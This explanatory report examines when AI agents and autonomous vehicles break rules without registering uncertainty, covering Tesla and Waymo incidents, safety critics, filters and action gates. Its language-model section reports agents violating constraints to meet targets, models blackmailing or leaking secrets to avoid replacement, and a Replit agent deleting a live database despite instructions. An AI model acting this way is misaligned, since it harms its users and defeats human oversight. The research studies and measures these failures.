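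Training can improve uncertainty estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched the outcome. In two text-based environments, its early estimates became useful for predicting which tasks it would fail, and it still succeeded as often as before. The agent mainly learned which tasks were hard for it, and the method helped much less in predicting which attempts at a given task would fail. Results in the simulated store WebShop were inconclusive.

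An agent can also identify a problem correctly and still act wrongly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered command-line tasks so that nobody could properly complete them, for example by asking for eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but gave a fully correct response in only 26. A fully correct response also required declining in a set way and giving the right reason, so the gap partly reflects the form of the response. Chen and colleagues then searched for better prompts and control rules around the same model, and the score rose from 45% to 94% on the tasks used for the search. In a similar search on customer-service tasks, the score on new tasks stayed at 25%, and the agent completed only 28% of the feasible new tasks, down from 59%.

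Like the robot experiments, most of these studies measure whether the agent finishes its task. An agent perfectly calibrated about success would therefore report high confidence just before making a forbidden payment that completed its task.

### When asking for help provably works

The best support for uncertainty triggers comes from two theorems about an agent that learns from a person and asks for help when unsure. Both show that the agent asks less and less over time, yet stays nearly as safe as the person.

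*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that imitates a demonstrator. The agent starts with a weighted list of candidate models of the demonstrator and adjusts the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At every step it considers only the leading models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose three leading models give "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and "roll" the rest. The lowest values are 0.3 for stopping and 0.1 for rolling, so the agent asks with probability 0.6. If all three give rolling about 0.98, it almost never asks.

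Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero and that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. They assume that the true demonstrator is on the list. A parameter α sets how much weight a model needs to count as leading, and designers have to set it well below the true model's starting weight w, because the true model stays among the leaders throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. The bound on unlikely events also requires that the world respond to an action the same way whoever takes it.

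The protection is clearest for things the demonstrator would never do. If the true model is among the leaders and gives an action zero probability, the lowest value is also zero, so the agent never takes that action. For events that are merely rare, the proven bound is very loose. Even with two actions, a single time step, w = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the formula limits the risk only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10⁻²¹⁴. In practice the method may do far better. In a toy simulation, an agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit.

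*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe and defines the agent's overall safety as the product of these probabilities. Small risks therefore add up, and a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps gives an overall chance of only 37%. The agent never observes these probabilities and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do.

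Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the safe action in one doesn't help the agent find it in another, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

The positive theorem needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. And knowledge must transfer between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues write as

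|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do here. Under these assumptions, as the run gets longer, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor falls to zero.

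Their algorithm is a kind of uncertainty trigger, but it measures familiarity only by what the mentor has done. Before acting, the agent looks for the nearest situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor took the action it now proposes. If that situation is too far away, it asks. At the forklift lane, 10,000 unchecked crossings would not add to the robot's familiarity. It could roll over the line without asking only if a mentor, when asked, had rolled in a close enough situation.

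The agent has to ask many questions when situations are complicated. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if one number describes each situation, the formula gives about 100,000 questions over a million steps and a safety gap of about 0.01. If ten numbers describe each situation, it gives about 720,000 questions and a gap of about 0.5.

Confident violations in the warehouse would break different assumptions of these theorems.

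| How the confident violation arises | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| The demonstrators rolled over the line | The mentor is safe |
| The manager changed the rule after training | The mentor's policy stays fixed (Plaut), or the list includes a demonstrator who changes in this way (Cohen) |
| To the policy, the lane looks like any other aisle | Safe actions transfer between similar situations |
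| All the networks learned the same mistake | The true demonstrator is among the leading models |

The first row matters most because there the robot breaks the rule even though the theorems hold. Both guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent whose mentor rolls over the line will learn to do the same. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

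Under the theorems, an agent with a safe mentor doesn't need to know how bad a violation is, because the mentor already takes the harm into account when choosing actions. Better uncertainty estimates alone can't remove that need.

In the third row, the assumption fails if the robot's measure of distance doesn't account for the paint. Two camera images taken half a metre apart may look almost the same, even though rolling is safe at one spot and dangerous at the other. A very large L would satisfy the inequality, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to L. Engineers could instead use a measure that puts the line far from the aisle, but they would again be telling the system what matters.

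### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

Any estimate of a very small risk comes from a model that may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation offers little reassurance. Their test case was the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The full probability has two parts:

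P(violation) = P(violation | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(violation | model flawed) × P(model flawed)

Suppose the robot's model puts the risk of a violation at the forklift lane at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is flawed there, and a flaw would raise the risk to 10%. The possible flaw contributes 0.01% to the total risk and the model's own estimate contributes about 0.0001%, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possible flaw. The total is just over 0.01%, the limit that Chow's rule gave for the lane.

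One in a thousand is a guess, and checking the model's own outputs can't improve it. Labelled crossings or a second model built from different data could. The robot also doesn't have to plan everywhere. In an empty aisle, where a wrong move has a loss of 2, the same doubt adds about 0.0002 to the expected loss, and the robot can safely ignore it.

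## Have deployed systems broken rules in familiar situations without raising an alarm?

Cars under software control have run red lights and driven past stopped school buses. Some of these cases look like the warehouse robot rolling over its painted line, but a violation counts as confident only if the system's own measure of uncertainty was low. Neither Tesla nor Waymo appears to have published that measure for any of the incidents below. The public records are more useful for learning whether the car detected the hazard, whether it warned anyone and, in a few cases, why it went ahead.

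### Red lights and wrong lanes with Tesla's software

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), drives the car, but the person at the wheel has to keep watching and remains legally responsible. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Most of the other reports are complaints from drivers, which the regulator had not yet verified.

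Eighteen complaints, one media report and six crash reports involve red lights. In all six crashes, the car entered the intersection against the light and hit other vehicles, and four crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. A similar number of reports describe cars that turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road the wrong way despite the signs.

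The complaints about red lights mix two different software faults. Some drivers reported that the car's screen displayed the wrong signal. If FSD misclassified a red light as green, driving on was the correct action for the signal it detected, and its uncertainty about that action could have been very low. If it detected the red light correctly and drove on anyway, the fault was in how it chose the action. The screen can't reliably show which fault occurred, because what it displays may not match what the car is about to do. NHTSA has asked Tesla about such mismatches.

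Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. The repetition suggests a systematic error, such as the software having learned something wrong about that intersection, rather than bad luck. But it doesn't show how uncertain the software was, since it could also have been unsure there every time.

Some drivers also complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do at a red light. These complaints are the closest thing in the case to evidence that the system raised no internal alarm, but they are weak evidence. FSD may have registered uncertainty without displaying it to the driver. And if it misclassified a red light as green, it couldn't have warned of a violation, because it hadn't detected one.

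By December NHTSA had 62 complaints. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of every incident involving a crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline was to include how FSD classified the signals and lane markings, whether that classification was correct, what FSD planned to do and what alerts it gave. NHTSA did not explicitly ask for confidence scores. Tesla's answers were due in January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) let the company deliver the timelines in stages up to 17 April.

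The case seems to have produced no finding or recall since then. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still counted it among Tesla's regulatory problems in October. The article is about a newer allegation that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four incidents and no crashes, based partly on social-media videos. NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, these incidents would be good candidates for confident violations, since a clear street leaves little uncertainty about how to steer or brake, even when the car is driving too fast.

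### When the alarm itself fails

FSD does have something like an uncertainty trigger. Since 2021 Tesla has moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see properly and alert the driver, who then acts as the planner.

NHTSA began investigating this system in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In March 2026, having counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which explains the upgrade, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". In Tesla's files, NHTSA also found further crashes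 in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The true number of crashes could be higher, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently.

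These crashes are strong evidence that a deployed system can fail to detect its own impairment, but weaker evidence for the problem at the forklift lane, where the robot has a clear view of the painted line. A camera blinded by the sun is missing information, which an uncertainty measure is supposed to detect, so a better detector could have helped. If FSD had registered higher uncertainty in the glare and alerted the driver ten seconds earlier, the ordinary uncertainty trigger would have worked as intended.

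But drivers encounter glare and fog every week, and a system's millions of hours of training data include them too. A detector that measures only how unusual an image is could therefore classify glare from a low sun as familiar, even though the glare hides what is in front of the car.

NHTSA's next letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is the most relevant document in either Tesla case because it addresses the trigger directly. NHTSA asks for the confidence value at which each alert fires and for counts of the detector's correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and whether updates meant to reduce false alarms changed the number of missed detections. Any threshold involves this trade-off, since a setting that prevents needless alerts will also suppress some that drivers needed.

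The letter went out in July 2026. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for the answer about alert thresholds to 23 September. The public may not learn much from the answer. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or requests for redaction.

### Waymo and the school buses

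Waymo runs driverless taxis. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars passed such a bus. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's schools reported six more cases.

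Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars had detected the school buses and slowed or stopped. But Waymo had also designed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. After an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

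Waymo has not published how its software weighs competing aims, but a simple calculation illustrates how this can happen. Suppose passing the bus has a penalty of 5, and blocking a priority vehicle has a penalty of 10. If the car puts the chance that it is blocking the bus at 20%, waiting has an expected penalty of 2, so it waits. If a new prediction model raises that estimate to 90%, waiting has an expected penalty of 9, so the car goes, even though the rule about school buses and the penalty for breaking it have not changed.

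In this account, the software made a wrong prediction and also gave a rule too little weight. Waymo changed the weight, so the updated software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing. This was probably the better fix, because correcting only the predictions would have left the cars vulnerable to the next prediction error.

The cases also cast doubt on whether planning would have prevented the violation. Waymo says the software evaluated the consequences of staying and of going, and selected going. That sounds more like a planner than a reactive policy. An uncertainty trigger that called this planner would have led to the same decision.

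At least one of the six Atlanta cases must have had a cause other than the August release. By Waymo's account, the behaviour appeared only with that release, which most cars received in mid-September, and the first known event was on 22 September. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that the Atlanta cases began in May.

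### The car that asked

Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers came towards a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

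The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

The car was uncertain about the fact that mattered, and it stopped and called for help before doing anything dangerous, so this was not a confident violation. An uncertainty trigger could hardly have done better. The failure came from the fallback, a risk that Chow's rule represents as p′, the chance that the planner or helper also breaks the guardrail. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus by the time the answer came, which may have made the bus look inactive, though investigators have not said so.

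The stakes could still have entered after the answer. Suppose the car had put the chance of active signals at 60% before it asked, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

That drop is large enough for most decisions on the road. But if passing an active bus has a harm of 10,000 and waiting a little longer has a harm of 1, as in the forklift example, a remaining risk of 1.5% gives an expected harm of about 150, so the car should have waited or asked someone else. A system that treats any answer from a person as final makes the same mistake as one that trusts its own confidence, because neither weighs the remaining doubt against the possible harm.

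### Did the fix work?

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reported at least two dozen incidents in Austin by late January, at least four of them after the software update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. It said it did so because most of the incidents it had counted happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car already had the new software.

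The number of violations per encounter with a bus may have fallen after the fix, even though the total grew. The period after the fix was much longer than the two months between the faulty software's wide release and its repair, and schools, police and investigators were watching Waymo more closely by then. But the query shows that cars kept passing buses after Waymo had removed the cause it identified. The January case suggests one reason, since a better ranking of priorities does not help when the car receives wrong information about the signals.

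Waymo told Reuters that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Few school buses run during the summer holidays, so the cars had fewer chances to commit violations for part of that period, but the autumn term had been under way for more than two months by then.

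Waymo's broader defence is its safety record. It reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR noted that independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo also said that human drivers in Austin had been illegally passing school buses more than 10,000 times a year. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers.

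Waymo's crash record is a good reason to think its cars make the roads safer overall. It doesn't settle the question about school buses, because none of these violations led to a collision, so the crash figures leave them out. A fair comparison with human drivers would need the number of violations per encounter for both.

Waymo has said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000, they had about 60,000 encounters in the first 20 weeks of the school year, and the roughly 30 known violations in Austin and Atlanta would be 0.05% of them. This is a rough estimate, and the true rate could be several times higher, since nobody was recording most encounters. Even so, the cars nearly always responded correctly to a high-stakes situation that they met every day. The failures would barely change an average measure of performance, but 0.05% is five times the limit that Chow's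 rule gave for the forklift lane.

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 involved different kinds of failure. In one, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but slow down instead of stopping. In the other, NHTSA warned that cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo's planned remedy includes teaching the software to detect when it is in such a zone, which suggests that the cars had not always recognised one. This is closer to the silent failure discussed here, although a closed freeway is not an everyday setting.

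### Language-model agents that break stated rules

Researchers can read the text a language-model agent produces before each action and can question the same model afterwards. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) did both in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They wrote 40 scenarios in which an agent carries out a multi-step task and has to meet a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has one version in which the instructions require the result and another in which only the target creates pressure.

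Across 12 models, violations occurred in 1.3% to 71.4% of runs, with nine of the models between 30% and 50%. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a separate evaluation, the underlying models often identified the agents' actions as unethical.

That last result matters most here because these agents had the knowledge they needed to reject the action but did not act on it. Like the robot that has no penalty for crossing the line, they would gain little from better calibration. However, a judgement made in a separate conversation doesn't show how certain an agent was while it acted, and some of the agents may have been unsure.

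*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found something similar within a single run. The researchers placed 16 models in fictional companies and gave them a reason, such as a plan to replace them, to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Direct instructions not to do these things made blackmail and leaks less common but did not stop them. Models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that an action was unethical and then took it. The researchers had deliberately closed off most of the harmless ways out, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. The situations were also unfamiliar.

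In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway. In posts that Lemkin published, the agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when a query came back empty. This is weak evidence that the agent was uncertain, because a language model generates its explanation after the action, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused it. Nobody published a measure of the agent's uncertainty just before the deletion. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, a protection that works however confident the agent is.

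### Which cases fit, and what would settle the rest

| Case | Did the system notice a problem? | Is it a confident violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars running red lights or entering wrong lanes | Unknown; some drivers reported no warning | Possibly |
| Tesla crashes in glare, fog or dust | Too late or not at all | Only in part, since a better detector of poor visibility could have helped |
| Waymo cars passing school buses, autumn 2025 | They detected the bus, then judged that they were in the way | Probably, though the fault seems to lie in planning |
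| Waymo car in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Yes, and it asked for help | No |
| Waymo cars in flooded lanes | Yes, but they only slowed down | No clear sign of one |
| Waymo cars in closed construction zones | Apparently not always | Possibly |
| Language-model agents in the constraint benchmark | Often, when asked separately | Possibly, with too little weight on the constraint as the likely cause |

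The autumn school-bus cases are the closest match, and they probably qualify. The situation was routine, the company has confirmed the cause, and its account mentions no call for remote help before the cars drove on. But driving on does not prove that the cars' uncertainty was low, because a car can act on a conclusion at 55% confidence as well as at 99%.

Investigators could answer most of this question with one log entry per incident, giving the uncertainty score just before the violation and the threshold in force at the time. If a car ran a red light with a score of 0.02 and the threshold for requesting help was 0.1, the case is a confident violation. Investigators would also need the scores from ordinary red lights where the car stopped. If those were typically 0.001, then 0.02 was a faint warning, and a lower threshold might have caught it. If they were also around 0.02, no threshold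 could have separated the violation from a normal stop.

To find the cause, investigators would need to know the system's estimate of the situation and its objective. For a red light, that means the signal colour it registered, the actions it considered and the penalty it assigned to each. NHTSA has sent Tesla two requests for information. In the red-light letter, it asks what FSD perceived and planned, but not how confident FSD was. It asks about confidence in the visibility letter, but only in connection with impaired cameras. Asking the same confidence questions about the red-light case would come close to a direct test of the cause.

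A log of violations is not enough to measure how much an uncertainty trigger protects. We would also need to count the times when uncertainty rose, the car asked for help and nothing went wrong. Those successes produce no complaints or crash reports, so public records make triggers look less effective than they are. Waymo could supply the missing figures from its own files by counting how often its cars asked about a school bus, how often the answer was right, and how many of the cars that passed a bus had never asked.

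## What else can decide when to plan?

A rule can trigger a check regardless of the policy's uncertainty. If every Waymo car had to run a second check before passing a stopped school bus, the rule would have applied to the cars that drove past in autumn 2025. Engineers can also train a model to predict violations, test every action against a constraint, estimate the harm separately, or check actions at random. All of these methods need someone to supply information about which actions break a rule or cause harm.

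### Safety critics

A safety critic, like the one in Fleet-DAgger, learns to predict violations from recorded ones, whereas ThriftyDAgger's risk signal predicted only failure at the task. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained theirs to satisfy the equation

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) × γ × E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

Here cₜ is 1 if the state sₜ violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and E is the average over what may happen next. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, so a recorded violation gradually raises the estimates for the steps that led to it.

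Suppose γ is 0.9 and the warehouse robot always rolls into the forklift lane without stopping. Q is 1 once the robot is in the lane, 0.9 one step earlier, 0.81 two steps earlier and 0.73 three steps earlier. Q is 0 if the robot stops and checks. The ensemble's disagreement is 0.007 in both cases, so the critic can tell apart two actions that an uncertainty trigger can't.

When Q exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to lower Q chooses the action instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, such as pulling out a block without toppling its neighbours, and on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on the real robot.

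The main drawback is that the critic needs examples of violations. The researchers got many of these by steering agents into obstacles, which is harmless in a simulated maze but could hurt someone in a forklift lane. For the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, but performance was much worse with fewer.

In most tasks, the remaining violations happened when the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had predicted the danger, but the response failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the system could call a person instead. That works only if the person is quick enough, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a robot needs a safe way to wait when help may take too long. In five of the 46 unsafe runs that *SafeBranch* (2026) examined, a runtime critic also detected a real hazard and proposed the right repair, but the agent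 couldn't carry it out, so the system executed the original unsafe action.

A critic may also be wrong where it has little data, so Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a critic that outputs both a risk and its uncertainty about that risk. SEVI replaces an action if either number is too high. The critic's uncertainty differs from the policy's disagreement about what to do, because a policy can be sure of its action while the critic has little evidence about where that action leads. The critic produces both numbers in a single pass, which takes 2.6 milliseconds on the real robot, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for an ensemble of critics.

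The real robot had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching the motherboard. Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events during training and averaged the results over three sessions.

| What triggers recovery | Success of the final policy | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from an ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| Risk from SEVI's critic | 66% | 32 |
| Risk or uncertainty from SEVI's critic | 83% | 15 |

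Across this task and two simulated ones, using both signals led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. Using uncertainty alone therefore led to about 11% more unsafe events than using risk alone, and each signal caught some that the other missed.

The combined system still missed many failures. In a separate test of prediction on the USB task, it flagged 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions but only 57% after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cable. SEVI also needed 150 to 200 human demonstrations of recovery for each task.

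### Filters that test every action

A safety filter, or shield, sits between the policy and the motors and tests every action before the robot carries it out. In the classical kind, engineers write the constraint by hand and supply a model of how the machine moves. They often use a control barrier function, h(s), which is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. An action passes only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(present state)

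where λ is between 0 and 1. The safety margin can then shrink by at most a fraction λ in each step, so it never falls below zero.

For the warehouse robot, h could be the distance to the painted line minus the distance needed to brake. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and needs 0.75 metres to brake, each step lasts a tenth of a second, and λ is 0.2. Two metres from the line, h is 1.25. Another step at the same speed would reduce h to 1.10, which is above the required 1.00, so the filter allows it. At 1.25 metres from the line, h is 0.50. Another step at the same speed would reduce h to 0.35, which is below the required 0.40, so the filter lowers the speed. The filter drops the constraint after the robot has stopped and checked the lane.

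This calculation does not use the policy's confidence, so the filter prevents the violation as long as the robot's estimates of its position and braking distance are right. The drawback is that someone has to write a function for every guardrail, which is easy for a painted line but hard for a rule such as "don't spill anything".

What the filter does after rejecting an action matters as much as the test it uses to reject it. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several responses to a rejected action. With no filter, the robot succeeded in 45% of runs and a hazard occurred in 27%. Barrier projection, which changes the rejected action only slightly, led to hazard rates 9 to 14 percentage points higher than retreating did, with no significant gain in success. Stopping in place led to success rates 28 to 30 points lower than retreating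 did and was not measurably safer.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets an order of responses for when no candidate action is safe. The robot brakes, then backs up to the last state where it had a safe option, then searches again with more candidates, and finally calls a person. The paper recommends reporting how often a robot reaches each stage, because a robot that stays safe only by stopping constantly isn't useful.

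Learned filters can come with guarantees too. In Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a robot has a budget d for the total cost of unsafe behaviour, and may follow its learned policy only while

cost so far + predicted future cost + penalty for uncertainty < d

A cautious policy, which the designers already know to be safe, takes over when the cost so far, the predicted further cost and a penalty for uncertainty add up to more than the budget. If the budget is 1, the robot has used 0.3 and it predicts a further 0.4, then a penalty of 0.2 lets it continue, while a penalty of 0.4 hands control to the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget throughout training. The proof assumes that the robot's environment responds smoothly to its actions, that the model's error bounds hold and that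 the cautious policy is safe. The guarantee covers only cost as the designers define it, so an unsafe crossing assigned zero cost uses up none of the budget.

### Known and unfamiliar failures in one test

A robot that works from camera images has no simple h(s), and a learned substitute may be wrong about scenes missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses both problems with a filter called UNISafe, which treats an unreliable prediction as a kind of failure.

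A world model turns the images into a vector z and predicts the next vector for any action. A classifier, trained on labelled failures, gives each vector a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. An ensemble also predicts the next vector, with each network giving a range of possible outcomes. The uncertainty u is the entropy of all these ranges combined, minus the average entropy of the separate ranges. Subtracting the average removes the randomness that every network expects and leaves their disagreement. UNISafe then takes the smaller of two margins:

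m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ sets the scale. The result is negative if the state is a known failure or the prediction is too uncertain. The table shows the result for three places in the warehouse, using invented values with ε = 0.5 and κ = 2.

| Predicted state | ℓ(z) | u | κ(ε − u) | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| In the forklift lane without having stopped | −1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 |
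| On a wet ramp | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A filter for unfamiliar states alone would flag only the ramp, and a filter for known failures alone would flag only the lane.

The robot also has to react before failure becomes unavoidable, so UNISafe learns a value that looks ahead:

V(z) = (1 − γ) m + γ min{m, maxₐ V(z′)}

where z′ is the state after action a. The minimum carries the worst margin on a route back to its start, and the maximum assumes that the robot does its best to avoid failure from then on. V is therefore negative when even the best available actions lead to failure, as when the robot is too close to the line to brake. During operation, the filter predicts the state that the policy's action would produce. If V there is above a small margin, the action goes ahead. If not, a fallback policy takes the action with the highest V.

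Seo and colleagues set ε using conformal prediction on held-out recordings, which guarantees a limit on how often UNISafe flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar. This does not guarantee how many dangers the filter will catch.

A driving simulation shows why known failures alone aren't enough. The training images never showed the car inside one of the hazard zones. When the world model simulated a route into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump back to a safe place, so the route looked harmless. In another test, the data included some failures, but a filter without the uncertainty term still confidently classed unsafe states as safe.

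The largest test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, from 1,000 different starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Filter in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar states only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy, but it intervened far more than the other filters. It prevented more failures than the filter for unfamiliar states, but most of the additional ones became timeouts instead of successes. This is worthwhile when a failure is much worse than a delay. A version that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty failed slightly less often, at 18%, but succeeded only 54% of the time. On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50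 recorded sequences that had brought down the tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

The UNISafe paper acknowledges that a familiar prediction can still be wrong. In the warehouse, if someone had labelled unsafe crossings as normal, the safety margin ℓ(z) would be positive and the uncertainty u would be low, so UNISafe would let the robot cross.

### Gates by type of action

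Engineers can also require a plan or an approval for certain actions, however confident the policy is. For the warehouse robot, they could list every painted line on the map and require a plan before the robot crosses one. With 50 crossings a day and five seconds for each plan, planning would take about four minutes a day. This rule works even if every network in the ensemble has learned the same mistake, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody listed.

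Coding agents already use gates of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. File reads and searches always go ahead, as do edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier with more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion and sending internal data outside. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification for a bad action can't affect its decision.

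| Test of the classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in Anthropic's own work | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |

The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

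A later test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester worked through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The rejection rate was about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

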